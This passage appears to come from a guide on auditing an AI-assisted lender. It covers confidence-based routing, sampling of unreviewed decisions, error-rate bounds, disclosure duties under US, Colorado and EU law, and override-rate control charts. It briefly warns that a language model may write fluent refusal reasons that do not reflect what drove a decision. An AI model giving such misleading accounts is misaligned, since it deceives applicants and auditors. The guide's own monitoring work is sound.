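Many organisations automate high-confidence cases and send the rest to people, an arrangement known as the reject option. This can work even with badly calibrated confidence scores, because the threshold only requires wrong recommendations to score lower than right ones. Researchers measure this ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

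The 16 medical systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts scored 0.71 despite their enormous overconfidence. Ranking of that quality is useful. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on the medical cases, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach a reliability target that Sonnet 5 reached with 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right and wrong answers better. (Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the human reviewers would be right 90% of the time.)

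However, ranking can't show how many errors lie above the threshold, and there may be many. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports a test of an automated pipeline on 139 appeals. The pipeline attached "high" confidence to 72 of the 103 cases it got right and to 23 of the 36 it got wrong. If an organisation had sent reviewers only the other 44 cases, they would have seen 13 of the errors and missed 23.

The way the lender routes cases also affects what it can learn from overrides. If reviewers see only doubtful cases, the lender has no override data on confident decisions, even if it splits the override rate by confidence band. The system could therefore make the same confident mistake for years without a single override.

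Choosing which cases to review by their content can catch some of these mistakes. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), a small model drafted a note describing a patient as improved, with 0.90 confidence, after the patient had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Rules that looked for explicit warning signs did better than routing on confidence alone, but they were unreliable when a case was worded differently from the rules. The lender could likewise send every applicant with conflicting income documents to a reviewer, whatever the score, but it would still miss problems that no rule covered.

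People find confident decisions that nobody reviewed by examining cases the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

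### Sampling the unreviewed decisions

The lender should therefore use software to draw a random sample from the 5,000 confident decisions each month, since a manager asked to pick 300 typical files will probably leave out the strange ones. The sample should go to blind second review, in which the reviewer sees neither the recommendation nor the original decision. The reviewer should work from the frozen copy of the application and apply the lending policy in force at the time.

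An error means a breach of that written policy, such as approving a loan whose repayments exceed the permitted share of income. If the policy leaves room for judgement and the reviewer would have chosen differently, the case does not count as an error. Reviewers can also apply this definition to declined applications, which have no repayment records to check. This method can't reveal a bad policy, because a decision that follows an unfair rule will pass.

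An audit in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) is a good example for the lender to follow. The researchers drew 400 items at random from 6,913 pairs of test cases about rule-based decisions. Three reviewers judged each item without seeing the models' judgements or each other's answers, and discussed disagreements only afterwards. Two reviewers per file would probably be enough for the lender, with a third to settle disputes.

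Suppose the reviewers check 300 of the 5,000 confident decisions and find no errors. If a share *p* of all the confident decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a clean sample is still reasonably compatible with an error rate of 1%, or 50 wrong decisions among the 5,000. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit of the 95% range as about 3/*n* after *n* cases with no errors.

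The same arithmetic applies to *VERA-8B* (2026), a system that looks for audit risks in company filings. It automatically cleared 182 filings in its test set and made no mistakes, but 3/182 is 1.6%, so about one in 60 could still be wrong. The system failed a separate statistical test that its developers had set for certification, so they issued no certificate.

Now suppose 24 of the 300 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%, and the usual approximation gives its 95% range:

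0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 300) = 0.08 ± 0.031

The true error rate is therefore probably between about 5% and 11%. Among 5,000 decisions, that means about 400 errors, with a plausible range of roughly 250 to 550. The mean confidence of 0.97 implied 150. If the confidence scores were accurate, a sample of 300 would contain about nine errors, and 24 is too many to explain by chance.

The lender should report the range as well as the 8%. A participant in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues called recording the uncertainty of monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated". The range can determine whether a system passes. In the medical study, one system scored 76.2% against a reliability target of 76%, but Chatrath and colleagues did not qualify it because the lower limit of its range was 72.5%.

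Reviewing the sample uncovered 24 wrong decisions, but about 376 others remain undetected. The 24 may show where to look for them. If 17 of the 24 concern self-employed applicants, who make up 60 of the 300 sampled cases, the error rate in that group is about 28%. Reviewing all 1,000 confident decisions about self-employed people should uncover around 280 errors, most of the roughly 400 in total.

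### Rare and serious cases

A simple random sample gives little information about small groups. Suppose the policy allows the system to refuse loans for medical treatment without human review, and 200 of the 5,000 decisions are refusals of this kind. A sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. Even if all 12 were correct, the error rate among these refusals could be over 20%.

Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a separate sample from each class. The lender might take 100 of the 200 medical refusals and 200 of the other 4,800 decisions. If the reviewers find 20 errors in the medical sample and 15 in the other, the error rates are 20% and 7.5%. These rates suggest 40 wrong medical refusals and 360 wrong decisions elsewhere, or 400 in all.

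To get the overall rate, the analyst has to weight each class by its real size, which gives 400/5,000, or 8%. Dividing the 35 errors by the 300 sampled cases would give 11.7%, which is too high because the sample over-represents medical refusals by design.

The 120 home-secured loans need no sampling. Policy required a person to review every one of them, so a person should now do so.

### How long a sample stays valid

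Deng (2026) proves in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that a lender can't determine from past audits alone whether it can keep automating decisions. Deng imagines two worlds with identical records up to today. Every automated decision now awaiting a check is right in one and wrong in the other. The lender can't tell from the records which world it is in, so any guarantee about current errors needs an assumption about how fast things can change.

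Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. An organisation sets a maximum error rate and an allowance for how much the error rate might rise as the evidence ages. However high the scores in a range, the organisation automates those cases only if the upper bound on the error rate from recent audits, plus the allowance, stays within the maximum.

Suppose the lender tolerates an error rate of 2% and allows for a rise of half a percentage point a month. A sample of 300 with no errors, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1%, would justify automation until the sample was two months old. (Deng's own limits are stricter because they allow for repeated testing.) The sample with 24 errors would not justify automation at all, and Deng's procedure would return all those applications to the reviewers. Each reviewer would then have about 670 cases a month instead of 250, so the lender might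 start by returning only the self-employed applicants' cases and sample the rest again.

Deng tested the method with simulated audits on three financial-crime datasets. Very light auditing delayed automation because evidence built up slowly, while very heavy auditing used up the staff time that automation was meant to save. Fraud teams may also wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. The lender's task is easier because a second reviewer can identify a policy breach within days.

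### The automation-only share

Sampling measures the quality of unreviewed decisions. To track their quantity, the lender can use a measure from Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, a proposed framework for governing AI systems:

autonomy preservation = 1 − (automation-only decisions ÷ all decisions)

If every unreviewed decision counts, the lender's automation-only share is 7,000/10,000, or 70%, and its autonomy preservation is 0.30. Basir's example scorecard sets a minimum of 0.80, but that threshold is illustrative and not based on any study of real deployments. A lender that automates small, simple loans has no particular reason to meet it.

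Basir describes automation-only decisions as those made "without meaningful human review, override opportunity, or contestability", which can be read in ways that give very different results. On one reading, a decision is not automation-only if the applicant can contest it, so the 1,952 people whom the system declined alone would not count if they had a real way to appeal. The lender should choose one definition and keep it, because the measure is mainly useful for following a trend. For example, a rise from 70% to 78% without any change in policy might mean that a model update has pushed more scores over the threshold.

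The overall automation-only share can hide the changes that matter most. If the routing fault spread to another 100 home-secured loans, the overall share would rise only from 70% to 71%. But with 400 such loans in the month and 120 missed reviews, the automation-only share for home-secured loans would be 30%, where the policy requires zero.

The share also doesn't measure whether the decisions were right, and a lender can lower it by having staff click "agree" on files they haven't read. Basir's definition excludes such reviews because it requires reviews to be meaningful, but a status field marked "completed" can't show whether a review was meaningful. The lender would need to test that directly, for example with seeded cases in which the recommendation is known to be wrong.

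## Finding high-risk decisions made without disclosure

The lender's system declines 1,952 applicants a month on its own. They can still reach a person by contesting the decision, if a notice tells them how. To find the applicants who never received a notice, the lender must work out which notice each decision required and then look for proof that it was sent.

### What a disclosure can contain

"Disclosure" covers several notices. A notice before use tells applicants that an AI system will help decide their cases. After the decision, a notice of AI involvement tells an applicant what the system did in her case, a statement of reasons explains why the lender refused her, and a notice of rights tells her how to correct her data or have a person review the decision. A single refusal letter can include the last three.

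The notice before use is often a banner or linked page that every applicant sees, so individual decision records won't show whether it was displayed. The lender needs dated copies of its application page to check this.

| Law | Before use | After an adverse decision | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Prominent notice that the deployer uses a covered system | Within 30 days of the decision: what it was, the system's role, and the applicant's rights | Covers decisions from 1 January 2027 |
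| US federal credit law | Nothing about AI | Within 30 days of a completed application: the refusal, with specific reasons or the right to ask for them | In force |
| California privacy rules | Detailed notice at or before data collection | Information on request; an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU, GDPR | Notice of solely automated decisions and their logic, when collecting data | The same information on request, usually within a month; human intervention | In force |
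| EU, AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Explanation of the system's role, on request | Notice duty for lending starts 2 December 2027 |

### Colorado's new law

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026). The law replaces a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. It covers any system whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Consequential decisions are those about lending, jobs, education, housing, insurance, health care and essential public services.

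A case stays in scope even when a human reviews it, so the lender should expect to owe notices for most of the 1,048 declines that follow review as well as for the 1,952 automatic ones. It could argue that the system did not influence the 144 declines in which a reviewer overrode a recommended approval. But the lender owes those applicants a federal notice anyway, and sending the same letter to all 3,000 is easier than defending an exception.

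The law has wide exemptions. Insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant, and the law does not cover medical devices under federal oversight, fraud prevention or most decisions by health-care organizations covered by federal privacy law. A hospital that uses a system to decide who gets financial assistance must still tell patients about it.

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request further details, including the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data used. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong data, though scores and predictions can't be corrected, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

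A creditor does not have to send a second letter if its federal refusal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, and the law allows it to add a brief statement about the system to that notice. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade group, told the state that the least burdensome option was to pair the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure. It argued that even this would require lenders to draft the text, build it into lending systems, coordinate with third parties and train staff, possibly in two months or less.

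Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the Attorney General normally gives a deployer 60 days to fix a violation that the office thinks can be fixed, but need not do so if the deployer broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A monitoring report can therefore count against the lender. If the report lists missing notices in March and the lender does nothing, it will be hard for the lender to argue that the same failures in April were accidental.

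### The Colorado rules and the court order

The law required Colorado's Attorney General to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page records a first draft on 11 August. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter of 3 December, the Attorney General adopted the final text on 19 November. The newsletter describes the rules as adopted but not yet final.

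According to Staney, a deployer has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to finish the review, in which AI "may not assist". So after sending the letter, the lender will also have to log each request with its date and check it against these limits.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) set a deadline for xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The deadline is 28 days after the final adoption of rules under the 2024 law "or any legislation that may replace or amend" it, so it falls on 17 December if the November adoption counts as final. In the meantime the state can't enforce the 2024 law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado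 AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the order protects deployers from penalties for anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction.

The order came 17 days before the governor signed the replacement law. Staney treats the pause as covering the new law too, which is probably right. The law firm Proskauer quotes a court filing in which the Attorney General said he did not intend to enforce the old law or any replacement until the rulemaking ended, but it is now nearly over. He has also said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a statement does not bind later enforcement decisions.

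None of this changes when the duties begin. A lender will be better off using the pause to test its notices than to delay them.

### Federal, Californian and European duties

US credit law has required refusal notices for decades, whether or not the creditor uses AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a creditor 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A creditor that refuses must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the creditor has 30 days to reply. When a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the creditor to name the agency that supplied it and to explain the applicant's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors.

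California's rules are narrower than Colorado's in one respect. They apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The lender's 7,000 automatic decisions would meet California's definition, but the 3,000 reviewed ones would not if the reviewers met these conditions.

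California requires a much fuller notice before use than Colorado does. The notice must cover the data that affect the output, the role of any human and what happens to people who opt out. However, California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of the information in a consumer loan file. The rules are therefore more likely to apply when the lender screens job applicants than when it screens borrowers.

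In the European Union, the GDPR requires a lender that makes solely automated decisions with serious effects to say so when it collects the data, and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Applicants can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. These rules may still apply when a person signs off on the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

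Article 26(11) of the AI Act will add a duty to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. This duty starts on the same postponed date as the Act's logging duties. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect on lending before that date.

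### Matching decisions to notices

With those duties written down, software can run the check in four steps.

1. **Classify the decision.** The software works out from the final decision, the type of credit and the applicant's location which laws and policies apply. It should ignore the stored risk class, which may be wrong.
2. **Derive the notice and its deadline.** Suppose a Colorado applicant completes her application on 4 January 2027 and the lender declines it on 22 January. The federal clock started with the application and runs out on 3 February. Colorado's started with the decision and runs out on 21 February. A combined letter has to meet the earlier date.
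3. **Match the decision to proof of sending.** An entry showing that the software created a letter is not proof. The lender needs the mailing company's dispatch record, or confirmation that the applicant's email provider accepted the message. It should compare the date with the deadline, since a letter sent on day 35 matches the decision but is late.
4. **Sort the unmatched decisions.** Some are not yet due. In others a letter exists but failed in delivery. For the rest, nobody ever generated one.

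The third step should match letters to decisions by decision number. Suppose the lender approves a man's application on Monday, then finds an undeclared debt and declines it on Thursday. If the software matches by application number, it will find Monday's approval letter and record that he was notified of the refusal.

Ten days after the end of the month, the lender runs the check on its 3,000 declines.

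| Result | Declines |
|---|---|
| Matching notice, sent on time | 2,910 |
| No notice yet, deadline still ahead | 60 |
| Notice failed in delivery | 20 |
| Notice never generated, deadline passed | 10 |
| All | 3,000 |

Excluding the 60 that are not yet due gives a lapse rate of 30/2,940, or about 1%. Counting them as failures would triple it to 3%. The lender has to include them in the next check, or they will drop out of the figures just as they become overdue.

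The 60 are also the cases where the lender can still prevent a lapse. Most may be waiting for that night's batch of letters, but a refusal that has gone three weeks without a letter probably isn't. A daily search for refusals with no letter after three days would have found it with weeks to spare.

The 20 failed deliveries and the 10 letters that were never generated have different causes. Deliveries tend to fail because of old addresses, full mailboxes and typing errors, and a few failures are likely every month. A letter that was never generated suggests a software fault that will recur in every similar case. If all 10 were for second decisions like the one about the undeclared debt, the letter program may be limited to one letter per application. Responding to the alert includes tracing the fault and remedying the missed notices.

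The lapse rate may include cases that aren't legal violations. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor has notified an applicant once it mails the notice to her last known address. If the letter comes back because she has moved, the lender may therefore have complied with federal law, even though she still doesn't know why it refused her. But if an employee mistyped her address, the lender is clearly at fault.

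### Refusals that the check never saw

The check covers only the decisions that reach it. Suppose in the same month 40 existing borrowers asked for a higher credit limit and the system refused them. The lender's software files these requests as account changes, outside the 10,000 loan applications, and labels them low-risk. Under Regulation B, refusing a requested increase is adverse action, so the lender should have sent each of the 40 a notice, but it sent none. Once their deadlines have passed, the real figure is 70 lapses among 2,980 notices due, or 2.3%, more than double what the lender reported.

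Someone has to look for such cases among the decisions classed as low-risk. Suppose there were 2,000 that month, mostly changes of address and payment date. An employee who hasn't seen the stored class takes a random sample and classifies each record using the written policy. If 40 of the 2,000 are misclassified, a sample of 150 has about a 5% chance of missing them all.

A search aimed at likely mistakes will find more of them than a random sample. The lender can pick out every low-risk record in which the customer asked for something and got less. If that leaves 200 records, one person can read them all in a few days. The random sample is still worth keeping, because the search can find only the kind of mistake its designer had in mind.

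The same search should cover approvals. An applicant who asked for $20,000 at 7% and got $8,000 at 15% is counted among the month's 7,000 approvals. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome includes materially worse terms than similar consumers get, if those terms are reasonably likely to limit access to the service. Federal law treats a counteroffer as a refusal if the applicant doesn't accept it.

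### New York City's hiring law

Letting employers decide which of their own decisions are covered has weakened a disclosure law in New York City. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer must have the tool independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

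In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers are consistent with widespread violations but can't establish them. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether its own tool meets this test and need not publish its decision. An employer with no notice on its website may be breaking the law, but it may also use no tool, use one that it considers out of scope, or have notified candidates by email, which the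 rules allow. Wright and colleagues named this situation "null compliance".

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The gap is better evidence of how the department worked than of how employers in general behave. The 17 cases remained "potential" because outsiders still couldn't see how each company used its tools.

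The department had also received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years. This is weak evidence of compliance because people who get no notice complain less, and because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline failed to reach the right office.

Unlike the students, the lender can see which decisions its system took part in. But its risk classes determine which decisions it discloses, just as the New York employers' private judgements about scope do, so someone other than the team that sends the letters should check the classes. Colorado's adopted rules narrow this discretion. According to Staney, they presume that an output matters once a decision-maker has looked at it.

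### When a notice goes out but fails to inform

A letter that reads "you do not meet our lending criteria" will pass the matching check but doesn't satisfy Regulation B, which rules out both general references to internal standards and statements that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A vague letter also leaves the applicant with nothing to dispute.

Colorado's statute requires less. It requires a description of the decision and the system's role, but does not expressly require the principal reasons. In a comment on the draft rules, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the student researcher Kerry Thornhill asked for reasons specific to each case. Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can investigate what went wrong. Borrowers in Colorado already get case-specific reasons under federal law, but a rejected job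 applicant may have only the state's notice.

Specific reasons can also be false. The system recommended approving the woman who applied for the car loan, but a reviewer declined her because her temporary contract was about to end. Under the commentary on Regulation B, if an applicant passes the scoring stage and fails a later human assessment, the reasons must come from the human assessment. If the letter program takes its reasons from the system instead, it will print the weakest points of her application, perhaps a short credit history. She might then spend a year building up her credit record when a permanent contract would have got her the loan. All 144 applicants whom reviewers declined against the system's recommendation would get letters of this kind.

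The lender can check for both faults by comparing a random sample of its 2,910 letters with the decision records. If a reviewer made the decision, the letter should match the reviewer's code and note. For automatic refusals, an analyst can change the factor given in the letter and rerun the same model version on the otherwise frozen application. If the letter cites low income but the system still recommends declining at twice the income, another factor contributed to the refusal. When a letter gives two reasons, the analyst should also change both together, because either alone might have been enough for a refusal. If a language model wrote the reasons, the analyst should test them the same way, since the model can produce a fluent paragraph about income even when the decision was based on something else.

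Suppose the lender reads 200 randomly chosen letters and finds 12 that are generic and 18 whose reasons don't match what drove the outcome. Together these make up 15% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 20%. Across all 2,910 letters, roughly 440 people would have a useless or misleading explanation, compared with the 30 whose notices were missing in the matching check. A random sample of 200 would include only about 10 of the 144 overridden approvals, so the lender should sample those separately.

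The readers should also check that the applicant could use the letter. Colorado requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. An employee can also follow the instructions in a few letters to ask for a review, and record whether anyone replies within 10 days.

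## Calculating the override rate and separating change from chance

The lender's override rate is 8% when calculated over reviewed recommendations and 2.4% over all applications. Organisations use both methods, so comparing two lenders, or a lender with a published benchmark, means little unless both rates use the same denominator.

### Choosing the denominator

American bank supervisors have mostly calculated override rates with denominators that include applications no person reviewed. *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual whose text dates from March 2007, divides overrides by all applicants. The appendix to the OCC's 1997 bulletin recommends two rates, one for all applicants above the cutoff (the lowest credit score at which the bank normally lends) and one for all those below it.

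| Overrides | Share of reviewed recommendations | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended approvals that reviewers declined | 144/2,000 = 7.2% | 144/7,048 = 2.0% |
| Recommended declines that reviewers approved | 96/1,000 = 9.6% | 96/2,952 = 3.3% |
| All | 240/3,000 = 8.0% | 240/10,000 = 2.4% |

A change in routing can change either rate, even when the system and the reviewers behave exactly as before. Suppose the lender starts sending another 1,000 fairly easy applications to its reviewers, who override 20 of them. The rate per review falls from 8% to 6.5% (260/4,000), while the rate per application rises from 2.4% to 2.6%. The lender should show the number of reviews beside the rate and start a new baseline when it changes its routing rules.

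Some banks in the 1990s lowered their override counts by leaving out borderline cases. They sent applicants who scored between, for example, 190 and 210 to an analyst, and counted an override only if the bank declined someone above that band or approved someone below it. The OCC called this inappropriate and told banks to treat the top of the band as the cutoff. The invented lender could make the same mistake by not counting low-confidence recommendations as recommendations. Since it tends to send those cases for review, many of its overrides would go uncounted.

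### Deciding what counts as an override

All 240 overrides reversed the recommended outcome, but reviewers can also accept the outcome and change the terms. ABA Risk and Compliance's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article for American bankers, includes changed terms in its definition of an override. Suppose reviewers approved 90 loans for less money or at a higher interest rate than the system had recommended. Including these loans would raise the override rate from 8% to 11% (330/3,000). The lender should count them, since much worse terms can amount to a refusal, but report them separately so that a rise in small price changes does not hide a fall in reversals.

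When a reviewer escalates a case to a senior colleague, the lender should count one review and at most one override. It should also record what the first reviewer thought. Suppose a reviewer handles 250 cases, overrides the AI in five and escalates 20, and the senior colleague overrides it in 15 of those 20. If the lender counts the escalated cases only for the senior colleague, the reviewer's override rate is 5/230, or 2.2%, which looks like inattention. If the reviewer had proposed all 15 overrides, a fairer rate is 20/250, or 8%.

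If a reviewer returns a case, perhaps because a payslip is missing, it has no final decision yet, so the lender should count it in neither the numerator nor the denominator. Once there is a decision, the lender should compare it with the system's first recommendation. Returned cases finish late and are probably more doubtful than most, so reviewers may still be overriding recommendations on November's applications in January. A monthly chart should therefore group cases by the date of the final decision. To compare two versions of the model, the lender should instead group cases by the date of the recommendation and wait until nearly all of them have closed.

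Some overrides are later reversed on appeal. If 12 of the 144 applicants whom reviewers declined against the system's advice win an appeal, subtracting them would cut the month's rate from 8% to 7.6% long after the lender had reported it. Each override should stay in the count because the reviewer did disagree with the system, and the appeal result should get its own entry.

Reviewers may also override the system because a rule requires it. The October 1996 version of the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners, distinguishes policy overrides, which follow special rules set by management, from informational overrides, which are based on facts the score leaves out, and intuitive overrides, which are based on "gut feeling". Suppose 60 of the 144 declined approvals follow a rule against lending to anyone in bankruptcy proceedings. If the lender programs that rule into the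 system, those 60 disagreements disappear and the override rate drops to 6% (180/3,000), even though the reviewers' judgments haven't changed.

### High-side and low-side overrides

In banking, a high-side override is a decision to decline an applicant who scored above the cutoff, and a low-side override is a decision to approve one who scored below it. "High" and "low" refer to the credit score, not the system's confidence, and a higher score usually means a safer borrower. At the lender, the 144 applications that the system approved and staff declined are high-side overrides, and the 96 that the system declined and staff approved are low-side.

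Banks generally set separate limits for low-side and high-side overrides, according to the OCC's handbook *Credit Card Lending* (2021). A low-side override approves a loan that scored below the cutoff, and the OCC notes that such loans often perform worse than those above it. A high-side override may turn away someone who would have repaid. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, advises lenders to examine the reasons for high-side overrides with this risk in mind. A lender can find mistaken approvals in its own loan book, but not mistaken rejections.

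A combined rate can also hide a large change. Suppose that next month reviewers decline 190 recommended approvals instead of 144, and approve only 50 recommended declines instead of 96. The total is still 240 overrides, or 8% overall. But the high-side rate has risen from 7.2% to 9.5% and the low-side rate has fallen from 9.6% to 5%, so the reviewers have become much stricter with both kinds of recommendation.

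The overall override rate can also change just because the mix of recommendations changes. If the system recommended declining 2,000 of the 3,000 reviewed cases instead of 1,000, the overall rate would rise from 8% to 8.8%, even if reviewers still reversed 7.2% of approvals and 9.6% of declines.

### The control chart

Even if nothing changes, the lender won't get exactly 240 overrides every month, because the number of applicants with odd paperwork varies slightly. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at the Bell telephone company, devised the control chart in the 1920s to separate such chance variation in factory output from real change.

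To draw one, the lender takes its average override rate over a stable period, perhaps the past 12 months, as the baseline. It then calculates the standard error, the typical distance between a month's rate and the baseline if only chance is at work. For a baseline rate *p* and *n* reviews:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With a rate of 8% and 3,000 reviews, this gives

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 3,000) = 0.00495

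or about half a percentage point. The usual limits lie three standard errors either side of the baseline, at about 6.5% and 9.5%. The lender plots each month's rate and investigates any that falls outside.

If nothing has changed, a month's override rate will fall outside the three-standard-error limits by chance about once in 370 months. With limits at two standard errors, the lender would detect real changes sooner but would get a false alarm about every two years from this chart alone.

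The limits depend heavily on the number of reviews. One reviewer handles about 250 cases a month, which gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points and limits of about 2.9% and 13.1%. Pooling three months of that reviewer's cases narrows the limits to about 5% and 11%, but gives the lender only one data point a quarter. In its 1997 appendix, the OCC likewise accepted that banks with few loans might need six to 12 months or longer to collect enough for a valid analysis.

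High-side and low-side overrides need separate charts. The high-side limits are about 5.5% and 8.9% with 2,000 recommended approvals, and the low-side limits are about 6.8% and 12.4% with 1,000 recommended declines. In the month when reviewers became stricter, the high-side rate of 9.5% would be above its upper limit and the low-side rate of 5% would be below its lower limit, while the overall chart would show an ordinary 8%.

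An alarm means chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be harmless. The fall to 6% after the lender automated its bankruptcy rule would correctly trigger an alarm at the lower limit, because the rate really has changed. To explain such alarms quickly, the lender needs a dated list of changes to its models, rules, staff and products. The OCC calls this a chronology log and also includes outside events such as a recession.

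The formula also assumes that each case has the same chance of an override and that cases don't influence one another. In practice, a sales campaign might bring in 200 similar applicants at once, or a team meeting might make every reviewer cautious for a week. If the lender's past monthly rates have a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points instead of the expected 0.5, the formula's limits are too narrow and will produce frequent false alarms. Limits based on the observed variation would be 5.6% and 10.4%. Before adopting them, the lender should check whether the extra variation comes from something it could fix.

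### Detecting small changes with CUSUM

A control chart is good at detecting sudden jumps but can take months to detect small changes. If the override rate went from 8% to 15%, the first month would be 14 standard errors above the baseline. If the true rate rose only from 8% to 9%, or 30 more overrides a month, the monthly rate would cross the 9.5% upper limit only about 18% of the time. The lender would wait nearly six months for an alarm on average, and would have almost a one in three chance of seeing none in the first half-year.

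The chart wastes information because it judges each month alone. Four months in a row at 9% are much stronger evidence than one, but none of them crosses the limit. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excesses from month to month:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + this month's rate − baseline − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the sum, and is usually half the change the lender wants to detect. To detect a rise of one percentage point, the lender would set it at 0.5 percentage points, so a month adds to the sum only if its rate is above 8.5%. An alarm threshold of 1.25 percentage points makes false alarms about as rare as those from the control chart's upper limit. In this example, the true rate rises to 9% in month 2.

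| Month | Override rate | Rate minus 8.5% | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 8.9% | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 9.3% | +0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8.8% | +0.3 | 1.5 (alarm) |

The alarm came in the third month of the higher rate, about the average delay for a rise of this size. No single month's rate reached the control chart's limit of 9.5%. The sum was last at zero in month 1, so the lender should first look for anything that changed around the start of month 2.

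The lender needs a second sum to detect falls in the override rate, which can be signs of automation bias. This sum grows whenever the rate is below 7.5%. The lender should also keep the ordinary control chart, since it is simpler to read and shows a large jump just as quickly.

Both charts need a fixed baseline. Some dashboards compare each month with the average of the previous 12, which misses slow changes. If the rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, the moving average stays about 0.65 points behind it. After two years the rate will have risen from 8% to 10.4%, but the gap will still be far below the 1.5 points needed for an alarm.

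### Comparing reviewers

Suppose all 12 reviewers have the same true override rate of 8% and handle 250 similar cases each. In a typical month, the highest rate among them will be about 11% and the lowest about 5%. A manager who ranks them will see one apparently overriding twice as often as another, and the order will be different next month.

Real differences in override rates between reviewers may also come from the cases they receive. The best way to rule this out is to have the software assign cases at random. Each reviewer then gets a similar mix, apart from chance, and a lasting difference in rates must come from how the reviewers work.

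Where reviewers specialise, the lender has to adjust for case mix. Suppose reviewers override 14% of recommendations about self-employed applicants, who make up 750 of the 3,000 reviewed cases, and 6% of the rest. One reviewer gets 150 self-employed applicants and 100 others, and overrides 30 recommendations. Her rate of 12% looks high beside the team's 8%. At the team's rates, though, her cases would be expected to produce

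150 × 0.14 + 100 × 0.06 = 27 overrides

so she made 30/27, or 1.11 times, the expected number. Multiplying by the team's average gives an adjusted rate of 8.9%, which is unremarkable.

The adjustment can account only for differences that the lender records. It also fails if one reviewer handles every self-employed applicant, because the lender would then be judging her against a rate set by her own decisions. Randomly assigning even a tenth of those cases to colleagues would provide a comparison.

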